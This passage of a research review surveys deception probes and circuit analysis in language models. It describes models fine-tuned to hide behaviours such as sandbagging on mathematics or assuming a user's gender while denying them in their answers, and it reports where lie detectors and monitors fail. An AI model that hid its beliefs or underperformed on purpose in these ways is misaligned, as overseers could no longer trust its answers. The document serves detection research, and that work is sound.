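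The judge did best overall. With a threshold that flags 1% of answers to ordinary instructions, the instruction-pair probes were near chance on most of the datasets in balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed). Lies told on request can be much easier to detect. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.984 on the convincing game with an instruction-pair probe on Gemma 2 9B.

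Lies in the knowledge report were the hardest to detect. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction-pair probe had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The judge could not detect these lies either, because whether "I do not know the answer" is a lie depends on the model's knowledge. Only the probe trained on the benchmark succeeded. Al Zami and colleagues found that an instruction-pair probe at a later layer ranked the lies well but still flagged none of them at the usual threshold.

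However, a high score on this dataset would not prove much. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while many of the honest replies are not. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

Some labels may also be wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used a language model to check the official answers behind the harm-pressure choice labels for Llama. It disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the official answer is wrong, a model that contradicts it may be telling the truth. The checker can be wrong too, and Cooney and colleagues don't know how much label errors affect published scores.

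### Checking what a model believes

A more basic problem is that models fine-tuned to lie may not be lying. Suppose developers train a model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying if it still believes that the sky is blue, but it may have come to believe the new claim or learned to produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight models trained to behave deceptively, including AuditBench, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

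They therefore trained 13 models of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, covering seven hidden behaviours. For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt describing it, collected the base model's responses under that prompt, and had another model edit them lightly. They then fine-tuned the base model on the edited responses without the system prompt. The models mention the behaviour in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, but deny it in the answer. For example, a model trained to treat the user as a woman answers that it has no information about the user's gender.

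Cooney and colleagues checked the beliefs in two ways. First, they discarded every response whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. Such reasoning is weak evidence by itself, because the training data contained it and the models could have learned to write it without holding the belief. Second, they tested the models on tasks unlike those in training. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman should translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French using "je suis allée", the feminine form. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on the belief in 60% of such tasks, and those based on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. Models trained to underperform at mathematics reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar problems. These rates need not reach 100%, because a model can often give an acceptable answer without using the belief.

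The second check tests whether the belief itself transfers, and earlier models did less well on it. One of them, which other researchers had trained to treat every user as a woman, assumed the user was a man in 23% of cases.

This kind of verification is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To show that a model believes something other than what it asserts, a researcher has to detect the lie by some method. The test set then contains only lies that at least one method can detect, and it probably favours detectors that resemble that method, which here was reading the chain of thought.

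### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors. The first is a judge model given the transcript, including the chain of thought but not the system prompt. The "Apollo" probe uses instruction pairs, following a 2025 design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. The "Did-You-Lie" probe is new, and its training examples include the question "did you lie in the last message?" and the model's yes or no answer. The last detector classifies the probabilities of the answers to 50 unrelated yes/no questions posed after a possible lie.

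For prompted lies, they used about 5,000 responses to trivia questions under 64 honest and 64 deceptive system prompts, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The medians for the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
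|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, partly because the researchers selected lies that a reader can recognize from the chain of thought.

The Apollo probe still ranks trained lies fairly well, but its threshold, which was set on ordinary instructions, is almost useless. An auditor would have no labelled lies of the new kind to recalibrate it. A mismatch between the base model's activations and the fine-tuned model's can't explain the drop, because Cooney and colleagues refitted each probe on every model.

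To find out whether the fine-tuning or the behaviour caused the drop, they gave an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompts for the gender behaviour. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were also at chance here (0.50 and 0.51), so they can fail without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop. This comparison covers only one of the behaviours.

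### Does detection improve with larger models?

All four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the rank correlation between balanced accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. Cooney and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark results, rather than by parameter count. The index can rank a small model above a much larger one. Qwen 3.5 4B scores 27 and Llama 3.3 70B scores 14. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.89 on Qwen 3.5 4B and 0.84 on both Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.6, the model with the highest index score.

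A simpler partial explanation for the judge's trend is that it had less text to evaluate from three older models, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which don't write out a chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.60 on those three and at least 0.74 on every other model in the comparison.

The study can't show whether trained lies about a hidden goal become easier to detect as models improve, because all 13 fine-tuned models come from two closely related base models of the same size.

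### Deception in the context or in the content

Lies induced by prompts also vary. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on Llama 3.1 8B with the Apollo design. Each training pair repeats the same true fact, first after a system prompt that calls the assistant honest and then after one that calls it deceptive. They cut the last five words of each fact so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely, and trained the probes only on activations from the remaining words.

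The probes use either a class-mean direction or logistic regression. They also differ in whether they take the last token, average over all tokens, or learn how much weight to give each token. Bajwa and Poesio tested them on held-out facts and on two outside datasets, AI Liar and Roleplaying:

| Probe | AUROC, held-out facts | AUROC, AI Liar | AUROC, Roleplaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-mean, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 |
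| Class-mean, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, all tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 |
| Logistic regression, learned weights | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 |

The best probe on AI Liar comes fourth on Roleplaying. But AI Liar has only 54 examples, so the small differences in that column don't mean much.

Bajwa and Poesio attribute the gap between the two datasets to where the deception is located. In AI Liar, the context determines whether a reply is deceptive. For example, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is made of polyester, and the reply is identical in the honest and deceptive versions. In the honest version, the system prompt says that the shirt contains no cotton. In the deceptive version, it says that the shirt is cotton and that the assistant earns a reward for selling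 it. The training pairs have the same structure.

In Roleplaying, a reply's content determines whether it is deceptive. The system prompt casts the model as a student who missed a deadline through poor planning and wants an extension. The same prompt is followed by one reply in which the student admits the poor planning to the teacher and another in which he invents a grandmother's surgery.

This distinction suggests that the high scores may come from detecting only whether the prompt encourages deception. A probe that did this would score perfectly on the training data and on AI Liar, but at chance on Roleplaying, where the prompt never varies within a pair. The actual scores on Roleplaying, between 0.55 and 0.71, are closer to chance than to the scores expected of a good lie detector.

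*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Kumar trained probes on factual questions under prompts that told Gemma 3 models to answer honestly or falsely. In 29 to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probes scored these examples as deceptive just as reliably as the ones with false answers, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both on the two models checked. Such a probe can't detect whether an answer is false, though Kumar points out that it could still be useful for detecting an intention to deceive.

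Bajwa and Poesio also suggest that model size could explain the failure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying with a similar probe on the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Cooney and colleagues later found an error in that study's threshold code. Correcting it reduced the share of lies caught from 96% to 73.2% but didn't change the AUROC. If the two versions of the test are comparable, training on context-defined pairs can sometimes carry over to content-defined deception, so the distinction alone doesn't explain the failure on the smaller model.

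Model size may not explain the difference between 0.706 and 0.964 either. Bajwa and Poesio tested only one model, and the direct measurement of size's effect that they cite, for probes that detect high-stakes situations, found a much smaller difference, from 0.887 on an 8-billion-parameter model to 0.916 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Running their pipeline on the 70-billion-parameter model, as they propose, would separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the studies.

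### One general detector or several

If probes do well on one kind of deception and badly on another, the training data may be too narrow, or there may be no single thing to detect. Kumar argues for the first explanation. He tested his probes on answers in eight writing styles, such as formal, poetic and sarcastic. On plain answers, the AUROC was at least 0.99 for all four model sizes. Averaged over the eight styles, it fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter model. He then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The averages on these unseen styles were 0.979 and 0.983. He concluded that the failure came from the training data, not the models' representations.

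Most of this recovery came with a change of layer rather than with the added styles. Kumar chose the layer again for the second experiment, moving from layer 27 to layer 34 on the largest model. At the new layer, a probe trained only on plain answers already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, up from 0.485. Adding styles to the training data raised the average to 0.983, and the varied data may also have helped him find the better layer.

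The new styles also leave the kind of deception unchanged. In a separate experiment, Kumar tested how well the original probes transferred between three datasets: the factual questions, roleplay, and MASK, in which a model under pressure contradicts what it believes. On the largest model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on roleplay and 0.147 on MASK. Retraining it at the layer best suited to the target dataset didn't help on average. The results for varied styles don't show whether the same remedy would work across different kinds of deception.

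Natarajan and colleagues argue that deception is too heterogeneous for one probe. They kept the usual instruction-pair design but wrote a separate pair of prompts for each of 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B. The default pair averaged an AUROC of 0.689, and the best single pair, selected on a small validation set, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

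That last figure is inflated because they chose each pair by its score on the test data. They describe it as a ceiling and ran two further checks. In the first, they generated synthetic data for each type and checked whether the matching probe did well. It beat the default probe on 12 of the 16 types and was among the top three on 8, where random ranking would give 3. In the second, they split each dataset in half. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Matching therefore has a real advantage, but the second check requires labelled examples from the target dataset.

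Two other results complicate the case for separate probes. Many of the 16 probes gave nearly the same scores, and a cluster analysis sorted them into four groups. Matched probes could also perform poorly. On MASK questions about known facts, the best one reached an AUROC of 0.697, up from 0.374 for the default probe. The matched probe still missed most of the available signal, since probes trained directly on the target data reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

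Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for that signal in the original training data. They trained a probe on Roleplaying with Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They described the activations by their first 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved the result on labelled target examples. They always fitted the probe's weights on Roleplaying, and they measured the final score on held-out target examples.

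Between 8 and 15 components were enough to nearly match a probe trained on the target. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to about 0.84 on sandbagging. The ordinary probe already did well on the other insider-trading dataset, with an AUROC of 0.874.

Standard ways of choosing components missed these subsets on the two harder datasets. Choosing the same number of components by greatest variance did much worse. Choosing them by largest weight in the original probe gave about the same result as using all components, apparently because that probe used directions specific to Roleplaying. This also weakens Kumar's argument against a single deception direction, which is based partly on the poor performance of a probe on the first principal component alone. The component with the most variance need not be the one that separates lies from honest answers, and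 a linear probe on several components still uses a single direction.

Yoo and Skapars say the search's scores are an upper bound because it used target labels. They also tried choosing components without those labels, by having a language model read the training examples at the two ends of each component and rate how general the contrast seemed. The 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider-trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. All of these results come from one model and one training dataset.

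### Do the findings conflict?

The measurements are compatible because each study changed something different. Kumar varied the style of one kind of deception, Natarajan and colleagues varied the kind, and Yoo and Skapars kept the training data fixed and varied the directions available to the probe. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of training facts, which varied in topic, explained only 2.5%. This is consistent with Kumar's emphasis on data, because Kumar's style instructions belong to the prompt.

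The conclusions conflict as general advice. Kumar's results suggest training one probe on more varied data, while Natarajan and colleagues recommend a separate probe for each expected threat. Yoo and Skapars's results don't resolve this conflict. Their search found a different subset for each target, which fits the case for separate probes. But the 19 components chosen without target labels improved results on all three datasets, which suggests that the kinds of deception have something in common.

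A better test is to train one probe on several kinds of deception and test it on another, as in LODO. The evidence is mixed. On Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets except the held-out one. Its AUROC averaged about 0.92, excluding the knowledge report, which is evidence against the view that every kind of lie needs its own detector. They also cite work by Ying and others in which pooled training did no better than the best single setting. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the Apollo probe's training data with more varied pairs from Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

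False denials of knowledge are the best candidate for a separate detector. Al Zami and colleagues had models role-play deceptive and honest characters, then used the difference between the average activations as a direction for detecting lies. This method requires no labelled lies, and on three of the benchmark's four models the direction transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset. On the knowledge report, however, it mainly tracked the wording of the reply. When they compared only lies and honest answers that used the same words, it generally did no better than random directions.

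They therefore built a second direction from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. Adding the two directions did not improve average performance across the datasets on Llama. At thresholds that flag 1% of a dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

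## Interventions on changed prompts: circuits and steering vectors

Researchers studying circuits and steering vectors change a model's activations as it runs and observe the effect on its output, whereas a probe leaves the model unaffected. These interventions provide evidence about what the model computes, but only on the prompts tested, which often all come from one template. The same change may have a different effect when the wording differs.

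### Finding and scoring a circuit

Subject-verb agreement is one of the tasks studied by Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The researcher starts with pairs of prompts. A clean prompt such as "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb, and its corrupted partner, "The books on the table", calls for a plural one. Let $M(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to singular verbs after prompt $x$, minus the probability it gives to plural verbs. The behaviour to explain is the change in $M$ from the corrupted prompt $x_0$ to the clean prompt $x_1$:

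$$Q_G = M_G(x_1) - M_G(x_0),$$

where $G$ is the full model.

The next step is to rank the model's connections. Even a model with 410 million parameters has about 80,000 of them between its attention heads and MLPs, so researchers often use attribution patching instead of testing each one. EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, moves the input from corrupted to clean in $K$ small steps and scores an activation $a$ by

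$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a},$$

where $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps and $a^k$ the activation at that point. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs, keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores and drops any that lead nowhere. Another method, ACDC, goes through the connections and removes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold.

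The resulting circuit $C$ is scored by faithfulness, as in MIB's circuit track. In this notation, faithfulness is $Q_C / Q_G$, where $Q_C$ is the behaviour that remains when every connection outside $C$ keeps its value from the corrupted prompt.

This score depends on several choices. In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that it can change with how the researcher removes the rest of the model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues found circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models. When they filled the removed connections with activations from the corrupted prompt, the circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. When they used zeros instead, the circuits' accuracy in the three largest models fell almost to chance.

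They also compared two definitions of a circuit. The strict one keeps only the selected connections. The looser, more common one keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. For one set of connections in the largest model, the looser definition raised accuracy by 85 percentage points.

Faithfulness is also a ratio, so it becomes unstable when the model's own behaviour is weak. Wu and colleagues found a prompt on which the error, $|1 - Q_C/Q_G|$, was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections and about 80 for a larger one. Suppose that on one prompt the full model has $Q_G = 0.8$ and the circuit reaches 0.7, while on another the model has 0.01 and the circuit −0.09. The circuit is off by 0.1 both times, but the errors are 0.125 and 10, which average about 5. Summing the behaviour over both prompts before dividing gives an error of 0.25. Wu and colleagues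 recommend this pooled version, although it lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The choice matters for transfer because a new kind of prompt on which the model has only a weak preference can make a circuit look much worse than it is.

### Different templates, different circuits

The usual measure of structural similarity between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

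$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}.$$

Wu and colleagues used it to study why circuits change from one run to the next. Part of the variation comes from sampling. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found a circuit for each set. To make these circuits more alike, they replaced EAP-IG's score with

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1} - a^k),$$

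which weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moved in that step. The new circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, although they were not consistently more faithful.

Changing the template had a much larger effect. They took 1,000 agreement prompts in many templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and for the name-completion task, IOI.

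They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list all the ways of phrasing the task. For the same reason, they doubt that anyone can reliably predict how intervening on a circuit will affect the model's behavior on a prompt in an unseen template.

The agreement templates differ in more than wording, though. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the verb has to agree with a noun near the start, so the model must carry that noun's number forward. After "The teachers the parent", the verb has to agree with the noun immediately before it. Both are agreement in the linguistic sense, but a model could plausibly use different mechanisms for them. Templates that keep the relevant noun in the same place would better test whether wording alone changes the circuit.

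Wu and colleagues also exchanged the circuits for these two prompts, whose overlap was only 0.13. With the circuit from the senators prompt, the model gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the correct one after "The teachers the parent", with a difference of −0.22 compared with 0.12 for the full model. The circuit from the teachers prompt worked much better on the senators prompt, where the difference was 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the full model. One pair of prompts can't show how often either outcome occurs, but it shows that a circuit can transfer despite low overlap.

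The hope was that sparse models, trained to use few nonzero weights, might be forced to merge the circuits for different templates. Among these models, circuits for different templates did overlap more as the number of nonzero weights fell. But circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, so the models may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

### Different circuits, one function

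Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again, after which the model should continue with the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from all four in proportion to natural frequency, giving five conditions. They ran ACDC on three independent samples per condition for each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

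| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Share of circuit accuracy kept by the strict core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

The strict core consists of the connections that appear in all five conditions. Two circuits for the same condition overlap hardly more than two for different conditions, so most of the variation has nothing to do with word frequency, even though the largest model seems in this table to use substantially different circuits for rare and common words.

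Performance tests also suggest that a connection can be useful without appearing in every circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping the connections that appear in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the performance gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. ACDC apparently finds one of several interchangeable routes each time.

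Bayat Makou and colleagues also measured how much the connections outside the strict core help on other bands. In the largest model, adding them raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band where ACDC had found them and by 0.733 on the others, a ratio of 97%. The ratio was between 81% and 96% in the other models. They describe the added connections as specific to one band, but the gains equal the difference in accuracy between the core and the full circuit, so they seem to have added every connection outside the core. The ratio is therefore better evidence that whole circuits transfer than that the connections unique to one band are useful elsewhere.

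In the largest model, circuits transferred better from lower-frequency bands to higher ones than in the other direction. Circuits from the two lower bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on the two higher ones, but circuits from the higher bands had only 71.7% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits, which contain most of the connections in the others. This is plausible, but a loss this large would still matter to anyone who found a circuit on common words and relied on it for rare ones.

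A circuit's own band also had a small but statistically significant advantage, of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that this comes from how they removed connections, because it disappeared when they used zeros. But with zeros, the added connections raised accuracy by at most 0.004 in the three largest models, which is too little for much difference between bands to appear. When they used average activations instead, the ratio for the largest model fell to 66%, although the difference between bands was not significant. Weak specialization therefore remains possible.

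Stronger evidence comes from a test that does not use the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the activation at the final position of one prompt, put it into another prompt, and checked whether the model produced the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time when the prompts came from different bands, and at almost the same rate when they came from the same band. The form in which the model stores its result at that position therefore does not depend on word frequency.

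A negative result like this is convincing only if the method could have found a difference. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads or the MLPs in the later layers confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule in these six models had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms, at least in a small model built to have one.

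### Why overlap and transfer can disagree

The two studies changed and measured different things, which may be why their results seem to contradict each other. Wu and colleagues changed the sentence structure and mainly compared which connections the circuits contained. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the words within a fixed structure and also ran each circuit on the other conditions. Their smaller replication is easier to compare with Wu and colleagues' study because both test subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M. It kept one sentence structure and varied how frequent the nouns were. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as repeated circuits from the same band, and 94% to 99% of the benefit carried over between bands.

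Overlap counts every connection equally, but transfer depends on what the connections do. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 60, for an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. If those 60 account for nearly all of both circuits' performance, each circuit will succeed on the other's prompts. If the circuits instead share 95 connections, their overlap rises to 0.90, but transfer may fail completely if one of the five missing connections is the only route by which the subject's number reaches the verb.

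The overlap expected by chance also depends on the circuits' size relative to the model. Two random circuits that each contain a share $p$ of the model's connections are expected to overlap by about $p/(2-p)$. The circuits in Pythia-70M contain about 31% of all connections, so random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.18. In the 1.4B model, the share is 2.8% and the chance overlap is about 0.014. An overlap of 0.37 in the larger model is therefore much further above chance than it would be in the smaller one.

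Near-zero overlap, as between the two template groups, is still informative because a few interchangeable connections around a common core can't easily explain it. But it could arise if the model has two complete routes that each work on both templates, and only a transfer test can rule that out.

### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran such tests on a larger scale in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or vocabulary but not the rule for the right answer. In one task, entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and completes "Box D contains the". Variants have more boxes, ask about a different position in the list, or identify the boxes by colour. The other tasks were IOI, addition, and sequence completion,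 in which the model continues a repeated series of names.

For each pair of variants $i$ and $j$, they compared the circuit from $i$ with the circuit from $j$ on test prompts for $j$:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_i, D_j) - f(C_j, D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness and $D_j$ is the test set. They counted a transfer as failed if the first circuit fell short by more than the sampling noise. Each circuit had 5% of the model's connections.

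| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

These counts cover GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, though not every model could do every task. Sequence completion transferred every time, which fits the results of Bayat Makou and colleagues, whose copying task is nearly the same. IOI usually failed in at least one direction, as the template dependence observed by Wu and colleagues would suggest. Whether circuits transfer seems to depend heavily on the task, so a study of a single task can easily mislead. The total also mostly reflects entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs.

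Failures in this table can be small, since they only have to exceed the noise, but some were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

Overlap was also a weak predictor of transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Very different circuits were somewhat more likely to fail, but overlap did not distinguish pairs that transferred both ways from pairs that transferred only one way.

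One-way transfer has at least two possible explanations. The circuit that transfers may contain everything the other one needs plus something extra, or the two variants may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not distinguish between these. They regard the seven cases where transfer failed in both directions as the best evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms.

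### A faithful circuit can be a mixture

One remedy is to find the circuit on a mixture of prompt variants. Rai and colleagues tested this approach by mixing two tasks that clearly need different circuits. In Llama, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the circuit for entity binding had 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks matched the addition circuit on addition, at 0.92, and beat the entity-binding circuit on entity binding, at 0.70.

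This circuit did not reveal a mechanism common to addition and entity binding. Of its connections, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A circuit that is faithful on a varied dataset may help predict or control the model on that dataset, but its faithfulness score doesn't show that the model handles all the prompts the same way. Probes trained on two domains at once have the same problem.

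Rai and colleagues therefore propose grouping the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method scores every connection for each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and finds one circuit per group. For all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, it put the two variants mostly into separate groups. In four of the seven, the circuits also clearly specialized in different variants. Random grouping achieved this in two of the seven, so the advantage is modest. On the remaining pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

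### What a stability certificate covers

Another response to unstable circuits is to keep only the stable parts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this with a mathematical guarantee. They make many copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, and run an existing discovery method on every copy. A component enters the certified circuit if the method selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies, and it counts as certified out if the method rejects it that often. Otherwise the procedure abstains. With high statistical confidence, the certified decisions stay the same for any dataset that differs from the original by at most

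$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples.

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, for example, the ratio is 5.67, so the guarantee covers five edits. Because $\tau$ must stay below 1, raising it further can extend the guarantee to six edits at most. Covering more edits requires a higher deletion rate. At a rate of 0.99 the limit is 68 edits, but each copy of a 1,000-example dataset would then contain only about ten examples.

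The guarantee therefore covers only small changes to the dataset used for discovery. Rewriting 600 prompts in a new template takes 600 substitutions, far outside the radius in these examples. The guarantee also does not cover the circuit's performance, since a component can be stable without being the right one. Anani and colleagues show a circuit for recognizing African crocodiles from which certification removed a neuron that responds to birds. This removal works if only some of the photographs contain birds. If all of them did, the bird neuron would be useful in every copy of the dataset and could be certified along with the components that respond to teeth.

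The evidence that certified circuits transfer is experimental. On image datasets with unfamiliar conditions, they were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary circuits and used up to 41% fewer neurons. In GPT-2 small, they used up to 80% fewer connections with equal or higher accuracy on IOI, a harder version of IOI, and a year-comparison task. These figures are best cases, but they suggest that the unstable parts of a circuit are often unnecessary.

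In the copying experiments on Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of connections recurred in all three circuits for the same condition, yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts used for the others as on its own. This is a counterexample to Anani and colleagues' claim that a circuit must be stable to generalize. They argue that a circuit that changes with its dataset cannot be expected to transfer. Instability alone is therefore a poor reason to predict that a circuit will fail, though certification is useful for deciding which connections to include in an explanation.

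### Steering vectors on new prompts

A steering vector has no structure to compare, so it can only be tested by its effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues made vectors for many behaviours from multiple-choice questions and measured how each vector changed the model's preference on individual questions. The effect varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and on some questions the vector shifted the preference in the wrong direction. Part of the variation came from irrelevant biases, such as a preference for one answer letter over another. The vectors often still worked when the researchers changed the prompt around the questions, but those for several behaviours did not.

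An average can hide such reversals. Suppose a vector raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points on 70% of prompts and lowers it by 20 points on the other 30%. The average effect is a rise of 15 points, so the researcher might report that the vector works. But if only 40% of prompts were the kind on which refusal rises, the average effect would be zero. Results for individual prompts, or at least the share on which refusal fell, would give readers some warning that the average could change this way.

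The strength of a steering vector matters as much as its direction. A researcher who chooses the best strength separately for each test set is partly refitting the tool, as when recalibrating a probe's threshold with new labels. A strict transfer test keeps the vector, layer and strength fixed. The researcher also has to repeat the checks for side effects, because a strength that leaves ordinary answers intact on short questions might garble them on long ones.

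### From the tested prompts to others

The copying task shows what interventions add to probes. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the information distinguishing rare from common words occupies a small subspace, of 12 to 32 dimensions, in the model's activations. A probe might well detect this information, and a researcher could take that as a sign that the model processes the two kinds of word differently. But the model still copied the right word after activations were exchanged between frequency bands, which shows, as only an intervention could, that the difference hardly matters for this task.

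An intervention changes one part of a network, while the prompt determines what the rest of the network does. On another prompt, the same connection may carry different information, or the model may reach its answer through parts the researcher didn't change. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite work in which other attention heads took over after researchers disabled an important one, so even a finding of no effect may hold only where such a backup exists.

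Extending a result to new prompts therefore requires evidence that the model uses the same mechanism on them. One direct test is to repeat the intervention on a sample of the new prompts, keeping everything else fixed. This requires no new theory, but it does require new prompts with known correct answers.

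## Forecasts: using a model's internals to predict its behaviour on unseen inputs

Researchers can also test an interpretation by studying a model on familiar inputs, forecasting what it will do on unfamiliar ones, and running it to check. Lee and colleagues list this ability to predict as one of their three criteria for interpretability claims.

A forecast is scored against the model's own behaviour. This differs from the probes tested on held-out datasets, such as a detector of malicious prompts, which is scored on whether the prompt is malicious, regardless of what the model does with it. A forecast that the model will make errors can therefore be right even though the mechanism has broken down.

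### Predicting errors from a model's intermediate steps

Huang and colleagues predict whether Llama 3 8B Instruct answers correctly. They use five tasks and shift each in two ways:

| Task | Familiar version | Shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Price range | Does a price lie between two bounds? | Lira instead of dollars; typing errors |
| IOI | Which name appears only once in a sentence? | Names of Chinese poets; a short story followed by a question |
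| RAVEL | Which country is a city in? One example precedes the question | Template in Japanese; two examples from the same country |
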